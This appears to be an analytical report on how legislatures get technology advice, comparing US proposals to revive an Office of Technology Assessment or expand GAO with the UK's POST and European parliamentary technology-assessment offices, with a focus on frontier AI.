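On October 29, 2026, Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to revive the Office of Technology Assessment as the Congressional Office of Technology. His cosponsors were three other Democrats and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. One of the Democrats, Sean Casten of Illinois, explained his support in Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). He said he was confident in his ability to evaluate energy technologies but could not claim the same expertise in cybersecurity or gene drives, which spread altered genes through wild populations.

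The bill, H.R. 10946, would require the office to answer questions within two weeks (Will, 2026, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*). The office could employ scientists and engineers on leave from universities, research groups and industry for up to a year. It would have to coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid duplicating their work. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act*, the office would also write deeper, long-term assessments, and both parties would share in governing it.

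The previous version, Takano's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023), was meant to correct OTA's faults. Any member could have requested an assessment, although the board would have reviewed the request. The office would have tried to do equal numbers of studies for each party. Staff could have briefed members from existing research without waiting for the board, and the office would have had to publish its completed findings, subject to the 1972 Act's exceptions. Party leaders in each chamber would have chosen the board members jointly.

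That version amended the 1972 Act and kept many of its rules, including the board's power to subpoena documents and the ban on running test facilities. If the 2026 bill does the same, the new office would have stronger legal power to obtain documents from private developers than GAO has. A board evenly split between the parties would still have to agree to a subpoena, and a developer might fight it in court.

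The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created to study biotechnology and national security, drafted the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026*, a bill to create an Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor. The speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate (a senior member of the majority party) would appoint the adviser for a renewable five-year term. They would choose from six candidates recommended by one committee in each chamber: three from the Congressional Research Service and three from GAO's technology team.

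Limiting the choice to career staff would make it harder to appoint a party loyalist or somebody straight from industry. But the minority party would have no guaranteed say in the final choice, and either chamber could remove the adviser by its own resolution. A House majority that disliked the adviser's view of an AI bill could do so without the Senate or any votes from the other party. OTA's evenly split board gave its director better protection from a hostile majority. The draft also gives the two leaders 90 days to carry out the paragraph on removing the adviser, when it evidently means the one on appointment.

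The adviser's staff would give assessments and lessons in science or technology to any member or committee that asked. They would help committees recruit technical staff and keep a database of congressional fellows. They would hold monthly briefings with contributions from "leaders in technology industries", but the draft does not guarantee independent researchers or critics a place at them. The draft also lets the office use unpaid staff, so an outside donor or company might support the people who advise Congress.

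POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that helps legislatures use technology, has proposed a much more modest office, the Congressional Capacity and Technology Office (C-TECH). Wilson (2026), in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, asked House appropriators for $1 million to create it. Six staff would train House members and their aides to use approved AI tools, hold office hours and write practical guides. C-TECH would not assess how dangerous a model is, but it might still improve lawmakers' judgment, because people who regularly use AI systems learn something about their strengths and mistakes. The House often takes more than a year to authorize new tools, by which time the developer may have replaced them.

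The table compares the three proposals. Its entries for the Congressional Office of Technology are based on the 1972 Act's rules on the board and on information, which the 2023 version would largely have kept.

| | Congressional Office of Technology | Tech CONNECT Act | C-TECH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Board with six members from each party | Single adviser, no board | Independent, nonpartisan House office |
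| Appointment of head | Board appoints a director for six years | Speaker and Senate president pro tempore appoint from six candidates | Left to the House |
| Funding | No amount in the bill; $6 million in recent requests | No amount in the draft | $1 million requested |
| Main work | Answers within two weeks and longer assessments | Assessments, briefings and help with hiring | Training in AI tools |
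| Information from executive agencies | Agencies must supply it on request | Agencies must disclose it unless a law forbids this | No special right |
| Information from developers | Board can issue subpoenas | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Latest known status | Introduced October 29, 2026 | Awaiting sponsors in July 2026 | Funding request made in March 2026 |

None of the three is close to operating. The House bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Support for earlier versions fell, by Duffany's count, from 51 cosponsors in the Congress that began in 2019 to 31 in the next and 11 in the one after that. Obernolte's support helps the current bill, and four of its five sponsors belong to the party that is about to take control. In July, the commission was still promoting the Tech CONNECT Act for introduction in both chambers. C-TECH needs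 money and the House's agreement to set it up, but it would not need the Senate to adopt a new advisory system.

Funding could be as large an obstacle as legislation. Takano (2024), in *Prepared Remarks for Representative Mark Takano*, asked for $6 million to restore OTA, which was "already authorized", and 34 House Democrats requested the same amount in 2025. The House had included $6 million for OTA in a draft spending bill for fiscal year 2020, but the Senate removed it. Adjusted for inflation, $6 million is about an eighth of OTA's 1995 budget. An office of that size could answer questions and perhaps finish a few substantial studies a year, but it could not replace OTA at its peak.

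### Whether a larger GAO would be enough

GAO already has scientists, auditors, established review procedures and an enforceable right to agency records. Sterling Thomas, its chief scientist, says the team can meet "almost any congressional S&T [science and technology] need". Expanding GAO would avoid the expense of administering a second office and the accusation of duplication that Republicans made against OTA in 1995. A 2019 review by the National Academy of Public Administration, commissioned by Congress, also favored strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and adding a small advisory office, rather than reviving OTA. The Tech CONNECT draft derives from the proposal for that advisory office.

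The biotechnology commission has drafted a companion bill to make GAO's team permanent. Under its *Tech FUTURES Act* (2026), the comptroller general would appoint the team's director in consultation with the relevant committees. Any member or committee could ask the team to help analyze a technology assessment or recommendation that the president or an executive agency had sent to Congress. This would be particularly useful for AI, because if the Commerce Department told Congress that a model was safe enough to release, a skeptical senator could get a second opinion from people with a legal right to see the department's records. The commission's fact sheet, *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026*, also calls for more money to scan for emerging technologies. The commission was still looking for sponsors in July.

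Schuman nevertheless wants an independent technology office with its own budget line and close ties to members. One of his reasons is the culture of an audit agency, where a technology team has to compete for staff and attention with thousands of other duties. He also considers the team vulnerable. The cut proposed in 2025 would have damaged GAO's technology assessments even though it had nothing to do with their quality, and a new comptroller general could shrink the team without a vote in Congress. In an earlier report, Schuman and Zachary Graves recommended that a new office also work faster than OTA, serve ordinary members better and give its director more power.

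The argument for a separate budget line is weaker than it looks. OTA had one, which made it easy for Congress to abolish the office in a single decision. GAO took a large cut the same year but survived, and in 2025 it escaped a much larger one. A small office inside a big agency can lose staff unnoticed, but it is also protected by being part of an institution that many committees need. These two episodes suggest that a new office would be more at risk of closure than GAO's team.

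The arguments about governance and speed are better. GAO cannot offer both parties a formal share in choosing and supervising studies, and under its order of priorities most individual members have to wait. Before a vote, an answer within two weeks on a disputed claim about AI would be more useful than a framework that took over a year and a half to write. GAO could give more quick answers through its Spotlights and informal advice without a new law, but its priorities depend on its head. A statute could entitle every member to a quick answer.

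More advice will help only if somebody in Congress has time to use it. A policy brief from the Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, argues that Congress has weak "absorptive capacity", meaning the ability to recognize, take in and apply outside knowledge. The brief proposes a new internal office as the remedy, but the same weakness is also a reason to hire more committee staff. An aide who covers AI along with telecommunications, privacy and consumer protection may not have time to finish a 100-page assessment from either GAO or a revived OTA.

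The quickest improvement Congress could make in 2027 would be to write GAO's team into law and protect its funding, because GAO already has the staff and access rights. A separate office would be most useful if it had a bipartisan board, served every member and kept the 1972 subpoena power. With $6 million a year, it would probably have to rely on GAO for much of the detailed work.

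## The UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology

The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) has been the UK Parliament's own technology office since 1989, though it is much smaller than OTA was. It writes short research briefings for the elected House of Commons and the unelected House of Lords, and puts their members in touch with academics. It mainly supports select committees, the cross-party groups of members that examine government departments and particular subjects.

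### From charitable funding to a permanent office

Bennett (2026), the head of POST, writes in *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology* that members had pressed for more research help for decades before a group of them created the office. Charities paid for it at first. Parliament took it over in 1992 and made it permanent in 2001, so members had seen years of its work before committing to keep it.

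POST has 13 permanent staff, eight working on research and three on links with universities. It sits in the same Commons department as the House of Commons Library, which answers members' everyday questions. EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, an old profile by the network of European technology assessment offices, put POST's direct costs at about £500,000 a year. POST then had six specialists, and Parliament supplied its accommodation, computers and training centrally. POST presumably costs more today, but even several times that sum would be far below the $22 million that OTA received in 1995.

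About 30 doctoral students a year spend three months each at POST, researching and drafting briefings under a permanent member of staff. They add the equivalent of about seven and a half full-time posts, nearly doubling the research staff. Outside bodies pay them, including the Nuffield Foundation, a charity whose 2026 fellowship appears in Research and Innovation Portsmouth's *New opportunities for the research community to engage with Parliament* (2026). The concern about donor-funded fellows in Congress also applies here, but less strongly, because several people check a POST fellow's draft and the fellow works for the office, not for one politician.

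POST's board includes MPs and peers (members of the Lords) in rough proportion to party strength, experts nominated by the national academies, and senior parliamentary officials. POST's *About our board* lists five MPs: three from the governing Labour Party, one Conservative and one Liberal Democrat. A party majority matters less here than it would have on OTA's board, because POST's board only advises. Under POST's *Editorial policy*, the office's authors and head choose the topics and decide what goes into each briefing. The old EPTA profile said the board determined everything POST did, so the staff seem to have become more independent since.

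### How POST produces a briefing

In July 2026 POST approved a project on the future of AI. According to POST's *Future research*, it will cover which models developers are building, what these will be able to do and how safe they will be. If it follows the usual method for a POSTnote, the office's main type of briefing, it will go through the steps that Bennett describes.

Members, their staff, parliamentary teams, POST's own staff and its board can propose topics. POST asks Parliament's other research teams whether they are already covering the subject. It then ranks the proposals by how much they would help members do their work, whether the briefing would be timely and whether POST's approach would add anything. The board discusses the shortlist at one of its quarterly meetings.

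Next, POST announces the project and invites experts to send in relevant published work, usually over six to eight weeks. Research and writing take another 13 weeks, the length of a fellowship. The fellow and a supervisor spend the first three weeks reading and deciding the scope. Between weeks two and five, the fellow interviews up to 15 people, who may include academics, companies, public interest groups, civil servants and politicians.

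The first draft is due by week eight. Two parliamentary researchers check it for impartiality and clarity, and by week ten POST sends it to outside reviewers, who have ten working days to comment. The reviewers include the board, academics, contributors named in the briefing, and the relevant government department or regulator. The head of POST and a professional editor review the final version in week 13. Including the call for evidence, the process takes about five months, so the AI briefing was unlikely to appear before December. It was still listed as future work in late November.

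The main text of a POSTnote can be up to 3,600 words long, with a separate summary of 300 to 600 words for busy members. OTA's full assessments were far longer, took two years on average and set out policy options. A POSTnote contains no conclusions or recommendations from POST, but it may include a table of "policy considerations", which are factors a member might weigh.

In a briefing on compulsory testing of AI models, for example, the table might list the cost to small developers and the shortage of qualified testers. A full assessment could estimate both, then compare a government laboratory with private testers. But OTA often failed to do such analysis, as its own 1993 review found. A member who gets a clear POSTnote before a vote, rather than a full assessment, may therefore miss less than the difference in length suggests.

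### POST's work on AI in 2025 and 2026

POST has published several briefings on AI since the start of 2025, but very little on the risks of frontier AI. Its *Digital technologies* list for February 2025 to March 2026 has no title on the subject, and neither does the list of everything it published between mid-May and mid-July 2026. Most of its AI briefings concern a particular use of the technology, such as police use of facial recognition, which POST covered in its *Rapid response* series of shorter articles.

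| Date | Title | Format |
|---|---|---|
| January 31, 2025 | AI and mental healthcare (two briefings) | POSTnotes |
| December 23, 2025 | Artificial intelligence (AI) and employment | POSTnote |
| April 8, 2026 | Facial recognition technology in policing | Rapid response |
| June 8, 2026 | Artificial intelligence for cyber resilience | Rapid response |
| July 16, 2026 | Facial age estimation | Rapid response |
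| Approved July 28, 2026 | Future of artificial intelligence (AI) | Unpublished in late November |
| Listed July 29, 2026 | AI models in drug discovery | Unpublished in late November |

Some of this work is relevant to general-purpose systems. POST's *AI and mental healthcare* (2025) found that every case of severe harm it identified involved people using a general companion chatbot for a purpose its makers had not intended. This gives members useful evidence that regulating medical apps would not be enough. However, the finding concerns harm to individual users rather than the large-scale dangers that the testing bills in Congress are meant to prevent.

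The June 2026 briefing on cyber resilience, an organization's ability to keep working through a cyberattack, comes closest to addressing frontier risk. In a short passage on frontier AI, POST cited a 2025 forecast by the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defense agency, that AI would make parts of cyber intrusions more effective. It also cited an April 2026 test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) judged a preview version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems".

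The briefing did not explain how AISI ran the test or how a better-defended network might have fared. POST gave more space to "edge AI", which runs on devices such as phones and laptops. The nine people it thanked all came from universities or an edge AI research hub, and none came from AISI or a frontier developer. The briefing also used both AISI's current name and the one it dropped in February 2025, without explaining that both names refer to the same body. These faults are forgivable in a short briefing on another subject, but the briefing gave members a government finding on frontier AI without an independent assessment of it.

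Members had already shown interest in the subject. Westminster Brief's *AI Safety* records that the MP who opened a Commons debate in December 2025 thanked two people from the campaign group PauseAI for helping him prepare, and encouraged all MPs to read a briefing the group had sent them. When a member of the Lords asked about superintelligent AI in January 2026, the minister pointed to AISI's work on emerging risks, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*. POST approved its own study of future models six months later. In the meantime, members who wanted help with these questions could turn to a campaign group with a strong position or to the government they were supposed to scrutinize.

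### Whether the briefings change anything

POST measures its influence mainly by counting citations. Bennett reports that 54 parliamentary debates, committee reports and Library briefings cited its research from January to July 2025. In the first six months of that year, people viewed its website more than 190,000 times, and 112 publications outside Parliament cited its briefings. POST also helped members and parliamentary staff get outside expertise more than 200 times.

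The figure of 54 probably understates how often Parliament uses POST's work. It counts a debate once even if several members cite POST, as three did in a July 2025 debate on AI in schools, and it leaves out private meetings. But it covers every subject, from steel to mental health. It also includes citations by other parliamentary researchers, which don't show that any politician read the briefing. The website figure doesn't show who the readers were.

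A citation also doesn't show that a briefing changed anyone's mind. A 2023 systematic review by Ouimet and colleagues, which Bennett summarizes, found that legislators mainly use research to make a decision, to think about an issue, or to support a strategic or political aim. An MP who quotes POST to defend a position she already held would count the same as one who dropped an amendment because of a briefing. The review also found that legislators are more likely to use evidence from a provider they know and trust, which favors an in-house office like POST.

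There is better evidence of POST's influence on select committees, because their reports show how they used the research. Committees have used POST's briefings to choose subjects for inquiries, define terms, explain difficult concepts and support recommendations to the government. This shows that POST contributes to scrutiny, but not how much the scrutiny would have differed without it. Bennett's account also comes from an insider. A stronger test would compare the questions that committee members planned to ask before and after reading a briefing.

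### Why POST has survived, and the limits of its size

Low cost and cross-party governance may help explain POST's survival, but OTA had both and was still closed. Unlike OTA, POST is a small team within the Commons administration rather than a separate agency, so closing it would do little to demonstrate thrift. Politicians also have fewer reasons to attack POST, because its editorial rules would not allow it to state a conclusion of its own, as OTA did in its missile defense paper.

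The drawback of this caution is that a member who wants to know whether a model is too dangerous to release will get a fair account of the disagreement from POST, but no verdict. Supporters of the approach can reply that members of every party can use the same briefing, and that elected politicians should decide how much danger to accept. This reply is convincing on questions of values but weaker on technical disputes, where one side may have better evidence and a non-specialist may be unable to tell.

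POST's small staff also limits it to about 30 major briefings a year on all of science and social policy, and it doesn't normally update them. Bennett says POST can work on any topic without specialists of its own because it draws on outside researchers. This works well when universities have already published good research, but much of the important evidence on frontier AI is inside companies and AISI. POST's call for contributions does not accept unpublished information, and POST warns that anything contributors send is subject to the Freedom of Information Act. A developer could still describe confidential test results in an interview, but POST would have little means of checking them.

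POST works with UK Research and Innovation, the government's research funding body, to place academics in Parliament for three days a week. One of them, Varuna De Silva, covers AI and digital technology and helped write the June briefing. His next briefing, in October, was about quantum computers and encryption, according to POST's *Varuna De Silva* page. Academics in these posts also train staff and help answer members' questions, so they can't spend all their time on briefings. The next group, due to serve from April 2027 to March 2029, will again include someone covering AI, according to UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Thematic Research Leads*.

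POST is also trying to work faster. With the Commons Library, it is developing short evidence reviews that outside experts would help write. In April 2026 it was looking for academics to co-write a briefing of up to 1,500 words on distributed technologies in finance, according to a call circulated by Research and Innovation Portsmouth. A similar briefing after each major AI release would be useful to members, provided the co-authors had no financial ties to the developer.

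### What select committees add

Select committees, unlike POST, can question people in public and recommend what the government should do. Most Commons committees have the formal power to send for people, papers and records. The government must respond to their reports but need not accept their recommendations. POST helps committees plan inquiries and find witnesses, and the committees draw their own conclusions.

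Several committees examined AI in 2026. In February the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered questions, including some about AISI, in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). In July he and two other ministers appeared in the final session of the Business and Trade Committee's inquiry *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). On June 25 the Treasury Committee wrote to the Bank of England about frontier models (*Correspondence to Bank of England on frontier AI models*, 2026), and it sent a letter on the same subject to the National Cyber Security Centre. In September the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough. Its chair, Chi Onwurah, also sits on POST's board, so she can tell the office directly what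 her committee needs.

Parliamentary committees have limited power to call witnesses, especially from foreign companies. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, repeatedly declined to appear before a Commons committee, which could not compel him while he was abroad. Most leading AI developers are also based outside the United Kingdom. A committee may learn more by questioning AISI's managers or the minister responsible for them.

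Neither POST nor the committees test models. If a minister tells a committee that AISI found no serious danger in a new model, POST can help the members ask which version AISI tested, how long it spent and what it could not examine. If the minister refuses to release the full results, the committee can criticize the refusal publicly, but neither it nor POST can repeat the test.

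## Technology assessment for the European Parliament and for national parliaments

POST belongs to the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA), which had 14 full and 11 associate members in 2024, according to EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2024). All of them advise parliaments on technology, but legislators control some much more than others. Members of the European Parliament commission studies from outside researchers. The German Bundestag pays a research institute to run its office. French legislators write the reports themselves, while the main Dutch institute works outside parliament and gets its money from a ministry.

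### Four designs

The European Parliament's committees nominate MEPs to its Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA). These MEPs choose the subjects, and a small secretariat hires universities, research institutes or consultancies to write most of the studies. A study usually takes months rather than years, and the Parliament pays for it. STOA can therefore find a specialist on almost any subject without employing one, but it has few staff who could challenge a contractor on a technical point.

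STOA's *EU civic engagement* (2026) examines how digital tools and AI could help citizens take part in EU policymaking. Its policy options range from governance rules to technical alternatives. STOA held a workshop on the subject in June (European Science-Media Hub, *Civic AI*, 2026). Like most of POST's AI briefings, the study concerns one use of AI, so it would not help a member judge whether a new model is dangerous.

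STOA also organizes events, and the choice of speakers matters. The speakers at an event on generative AI in science (summarized in STOA, 2025) included a director from the European Commission's own research center, who cited the center's GPT@JRC platform as an example of its commitment to AI in science, and a representative of a data industry association. They were reasonable choices for that subject, but STOA would need speakers with less at stake if it wanted to examine how the Commission uses its powers over AI models.

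The Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS), part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, has run the Bundestag's Office of Technology Assessment (TAB) under contract since 1990. The Bundestag's research committee commissions the studies, and rapporteurs from all the party groups oversee them. The Bundestag pays, but the authors work for research institutes, so politicians don't control their careers. The Bundestag could still choose another operator when the contract ends. A full study often takes more than a year. For 2023, TAB reported eight completed projects and five published reports totalling 1,000 pages.

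In France, 18 deputies and 18 senators make up the Parliamentary Office for the Evaluation of Scientific and Technological Choices (OPECST), which parliament funds. They choose rapporteurs from among themselves to hold hearings and write each report with help from parliamentary staff. A full study can take a year or more. In November 2024 a deputy from the far-right National Rally, a conservative senator and a Socialist senator published OPECST's report on AI after ChatGPT, which made 18 recommendations. As members of parliament, rapporteurs can turn their findings directly into amendments, but readers may find it hard to separate the technical findings from the rapporteurs' politics.

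The Dutch Rathenau Instituut depends on the executive for its existence. A decree by the education minister, Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap's *Instellingbesluit Rathenau Instituut* (2009), sets out its legal basis, and the ministry funds it. Dialogic's *Evaluation Rathenau Institute* (2018) reports about 50 employees. The institute belongs to the Dutch academy of sciences but has its own board, whose newest members come from science, finance, business and policy, according to Rathenau Instituut's *Jaarverslag 2024* (2025). Rathenau Instituut's *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026) describes an agreement with the ministry under which the main lines of the institute's program now last six years instead of two, with a review every two years.

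The institute has published findings that were awkward for the government, even though this arrangement would make political capture easy. It calculated that public spending on research and development would fall from €9.7 billion in 2024 to €8.4 billion in 2029. Erasmus Magazine's *Budget cut consequences* attributed the whole decline to government cuts. In March 2026 the institute sent parliament a short paper on the problems facing science policy, *Wetenschapsbeleid onder druk* (Rathenau Instituut, 2026). The education ministry funds the institute and is responsible for much of the policy that the paper criticized. These examples concern research budgets, however, and a finding that embarrassed the government over AI safety would be a harder test of the institute's independence.

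| | STOA | TAB | OPECST | Rathenau Instituut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the work | Panel of MEPs | Bundestag research committee | Deputies and senators | Own board, with program lines agreed with the ministry |
| Who pays | European Parliament | Bundestag | French parliament | Dutch education ministry |
| Who writes | Mostly outside contractors | Staff of research institutes | Members of parliament | The institute's researchers |
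| Usual duration | Months | Often more than a year | Weeks for an urgent hearing, a year or more for a full study | Six-year program lines, with shorter papers along the way |
| Example of AI work | Civic engagement, May 2026 | ChatGPT, April 2023 | AI after ChatGPT, November 2024 | Generative AI, December 2023 |

### TAB's ten weeks on ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. TAB announced in *Study launched on the impact of ChatGPT and comparable systems* (2023) that the Bundestag's research committee had asked it on February 10, 2023, to examine ChatGPT and similar systems, with a special focus on education. The committee published the result on April 21, ten weeks after the request. It scheduled a public session with experts for April 26, according to TAB's *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag* (2024).

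TAB had started work before the committee's formal request. In *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung*, Albrecht (2023) mentions holding workshops with ITAS staff on February 1 and with colleagues from the EPTA network on March 15. With a few exceptions, he stopped adding new information on March 24, four weeks before publication.

TAB normally commissions reports from outside experts, but had no time to do so. Little research on ChatGPT existed beyond technical questions, so Albrecht relied more than usual on social networks and online media. He prioritized collecting a lot of knowledge and critical questions quickly over established scientific evidence. He also put little effort into concrete policy options. Members therefore got a good explanation of how language models work and where they fail, but little help in choosing between possible laws.

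The paper still contained about 80 pages of analysis. Albrecht explained how developers train a model on huge amounts of text and then refine it with human feedback. He warned that the model's fluent answers were often false, that users might accept them uncritically, and that criminals could use the model for phishing. He also pointed out that a few wealthy companies increasingly controlled the technology.

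Albrecht wrote that nobody could foresee whether the safeguards in ChatGPT and GPT-4 would be sufficient, and he had no way to investigate further. Although the study took only ten weeks, OpenAI released a new generation of model, GPT-4, about a month into it, on March 14, without technical details. TAB knew little more about the model than the public did. Albrecht's comparison of large language models has question marks for GPT-4's number of parameters, number of layers and amount of training data.

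The government had no better answer at the time. In a reply to members' questions, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, it wrote that the available science did not yet allow a conclusive assessment of ChatGPT's opportunities and risks. TAB could offer the Bundestag something useful mainly because anyone could already try ChatGPT.

For the April session, the committee received Klüwer's *Thesenpapier zu ChatGPT* (2023) and Rothe's *Expertengespräch ChatGPT*, both by people connected with the German AI industry association. Rothe predicted exponential improvements in AI. Albrecht had been more cautious, warning that technological hype often leads to disappointment, as it had with voice assistants such as Alexa. Progress since then has favored Rothe's view. TAB's independence let members check what the industry told them, but it did not make TAB's forecasts more accurate.

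Wessels, who had also submitted a statement to the committee, later recommended a new unit spanning several ministries to monitor generative AI continuously. The executive would then be doing work that a single TAB study could not do. TAB treated the ChatGPT paper as part of a longer project on AI in education, a narrower subject than the safety of general-purpose models.

### OPECST and the nuclear industry

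Parliament created OPECST in 1983 after debates on the nuclear power program, the space program and a national cable network, during which members realized that they could not judge the government's decisions independently. Both chambers approved the office unanimously, according to OPECST (2023). Opponents of nuclear power have long complained that it became too close to the nuclear industry.

A version of this complaint also appears in academic work. In a study of OPECST's work from 1990 to 2017, Parotte and Delvenne describe a view they associate with the sociologist Sezin Topçu, that promoters of nuclear power strengthen their position by absorbing their opponents' criticism. If this is right, an OPECST hearing could help the industry even if opponents speak at it, because the program could then continue and appear to have passed scrutiny.

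The best evidence for the charge concerns OPECST's part in making nuclear policy. In 1990 the Socialist deputy Christian Bataille wrote OPECST's report on highly radioactive waste. Parliament based the 1991 "Bataille law" on it, and OPECST has assessed the government's waste policy ever since. The office is therefore assessing a policy that one of its members helped design. It has also sometimes criticized the government for doing too little for nuclear power. In 2021, for example, two of its members examined the government's decision to abandon Astrid, a planned advanced reactor, and called for more research on the technology.

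OPECST's defenders can point out that it agreed to study highly radioactive waste, which most similar offices consider too controversial for an independent assessment (Parotte, *OPECST et le nucléaire*). OPECST's *La préparation du cinquième Plan national de gestion des matières et déchets* (2022) also accused the government of a "serious democratic failure" because a waste plan for 2019 onward had still not reached parliament. This accusation is good evidence of OPECST's independence from the government, but weaker evidence of its independence from the industry, which had no obvious interest in the delay.

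A dispute in 2023 tested OPECST more directly. On February 8 the energy ministry announced that it would move the technical staff of the institute for nuclear safety research, IRSN, into the nuclear regulator. Opponents feared that experts would be less free to contradict the regulator if they worked for it. OPECST held a public hearing on February 16, with a deputy and a senator as rapporteurs (OPECST, *Compte rendu n° 160*, 2023). On February 28 its members approved six recommendations (OPECST, 2023). They wanted a review of the existing system first, independence between experts and decision-makers, and research and expertise to stay together.

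OPECST adopted its recommendations only 20 days after the ministry's announcement. At the meeting, it apologized for the tight timetable, which allowed its members to inform a committee debate starting that evening. But in July two OPECST members proposed merging the institute and the regulator, and parliament passed a law to do so in 2024. This looked to critics like a way to speed up new reactors. Supporters could answer that a merger kept the experts together, as OPECST had recommended.

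The new regulator's president told OPECST in early 2025 that parliament's continuing attention guaranteed his agency's independence. His claim deserves little weight, since he was speaking to legislators whose support he needed. More convincingly, OPECST also takes evidence from a commission on nuclear waste, whose president told OPECST that the commission's members are unpaid and independent of the French nuclear industry.

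Parotte and Delvenne distance themselves from the idea that promoters of nuclear power manipulated the whole process. They partly assume this position from the start, because they adopt a theory in which technology and politics shape each other. Their view therefore does not settle how close OPECST was to the industry.

If the nuclear industry has captured OPECST, the more plausible explanation is that OPECST's members share the industry's outlook. The evidence does not show that companies bought or directed its conclusions. Most of France's larger parties have supported nuclear power for decades, so balancing the parties on OPECST would not balance opinions about the industry. The same could happen with AI if the main parties all wanted a national AI company to succeed. An outsider could test for capture by looking for cases where OPECST opposed something the industry badly wanted.

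### Closures in Denmark and Flanders

Denmark's Board of Technology was famous for involving the public through consensus conferences, in which ordinary citizens questioned experts and wrote their own conclusions. Under the 1995 law that governed it, the research minister appointed all 11 members of its governing board, choosing four directly and the rest from nominations by unions, employers, local governments and other groups. Members of parliament could not serve on the board, according to Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), the bill that abolished the organization.

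On November 15, 2011, all the parties in the Folketing, Denmark's parliament, agreed to increase a research reserve by 300 million kroner. They paid for roughly 3 percent of the increase by ending the board's annual grant of 10.5 million kroner (about €1.4 million).

The government then consulted on the abolition bill and received 106 responses by the deadline. Most of those with substantive comments opposed closure, and many asked for an international evaluation first. Only CO-industri, a federation of industrial unions, supported closure. In the Danish research ministry's summary of the consultation, *Kommenteret høringsoversigt til forslag om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), the minister called the board's competence undisputed. He said the decision was about spending priorities and opening the field to others, including private organizations. He refused an evaluation because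 it would not produce more money for research.

Foreign legislators protested too. Bundestag rapporteurs from every party group wrote that they valued TAB's support on "complex and contested issues" (Deutscher Bundestag, *Statement for the parliamentary hearing on the possible closure*). The Danish research committee also praised the board as independent and impartial, but still recommended passing the bill unchanged (Folketinget, *Betænkning over Forslag til lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet*, 2012). It welcomed a plan to continue the work through a private foundation, provided parliament did not have to commit any particular resources to it.

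According to EPTA, the foundation opened in June 2012 and funds itself through commercial activities. It planned rules to keep projects independent of the clients who paid for them. Such rules can protect the findings of a single study, but a foundation that needs clients may still avoid subjects that nobody will pay for. This would matter for AI safety if the companies with the most money preferred to fund studies of AI's benefits.

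In Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, politicians had a much larger role. Members of the regional parliament held eight of the 16 seats on the board of its Institute Society and Technology (IST), including the presidency. The institute had four to six researchers. On October 24, 2011, the parliament's leadership decided to close it by the end of 2012. The official reason was that parliament should not finance research that others could do better.

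A working group of politicians had prepared the decision after examining three of the four institutes attached to parliament. The Green member left the group in May 2011, complaining that it was prejudiced and had moved too quickly toward closure. Parliament planned to replace IST with an advisory committee of legislators and scientists but soon dropped the idea. In July 2012 the Flemish government decided to move the research and much of the budget to VITO, a technology research organization, so technology assessment continued but legislators no longer had their own office for it. EPTA described this as a transfer of money from parliament to the government.

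Van Oudheusden (2013), in *The Politics of Independence and Neutrality*, examined why IST was the only one of the institutes to close. He found that IST had worked in private and that the media paid more attention to the other institutes. IST had also avoided taking positions to appear independent, while keeping strong connections to parties on the left. Its neutrality may have left it with few committed defenders, but POST is just as cautious and has survived, so neutrality cannot be the whole explanation.

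Political connections are also important in *De- and Re-Institutionalizing Technology Assessment in Contemporary Knowledge-Based Economies* (Delvenne, Charlier and colleagues, 2015). The article traces Flemish technology assessment to the socialist and green parties, which had criticized an industrial policy they thought neglected its social effects. Delvenne was not a neutral observer, because he had promoted a new office in neighboring Wallonia, but the article also includes evidence less flattering to the field. A Walloon advisory council took on technology assessment in the 1990s, completed four studies, and gave up in 2002 without receiving any formal requests from the region's parliament or government.

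Denmark officially ended funding to save money, while Flanders cited its view of what a parliament should pay for. Neither government claimed that the work was bad, just as supporters of closing OTA had praised its staff. Danish law kept legislators off the board and Flemish law gave them half the seats, yet both organizations lost their public funding within weeks of each other. Giving politicians a formal role is therefore not enough to protect an office if too few of them value it, as happened with OTA.

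### What the EPTA network adds

Three days after the budget agreement, EPTA (2011) protested against the closure of the Danish board, which it called a leader in its field. The network has no control over national budgets and could not change the decision, but it helps small offices share work.

EPTA published a joint report on generative AI in time for its 2023 annual conference in Barcelona (EPTA, 2023). For the next report, on AI and democracy, 19 members and associates each examined the same three topics in their own countries, including AI in political campaigns (EPTA, 2024). An office with a handful of staff could write one chapter and get comparable information from 18 others. A legislator who wanted rules on deepfakes could see what other countries had tried and what problems they had met. But the chapters mainly compared national policies and contained no new evidence on what AI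 models could do.

Cooperation on a smaller scale may be more useful when time is short. TAB's workshop with EPTA colleagues in March 2023 helped it collect knowledge before much research had appeared. In the same month, a member of Austria's parliament urged colleagues to ask two ministries for a study of ChatGPT-like systems and their effects on consumers (Nationalrat 2023). By May the Austrian academy's technology assessment institute (ÖAW-ITA) had written a brief for parliament, *Generative Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), with ITAS. The two institutes updated it in November 2024. At six pages, the brief is much easier to keep current than TAB's paper on ChatGPT.

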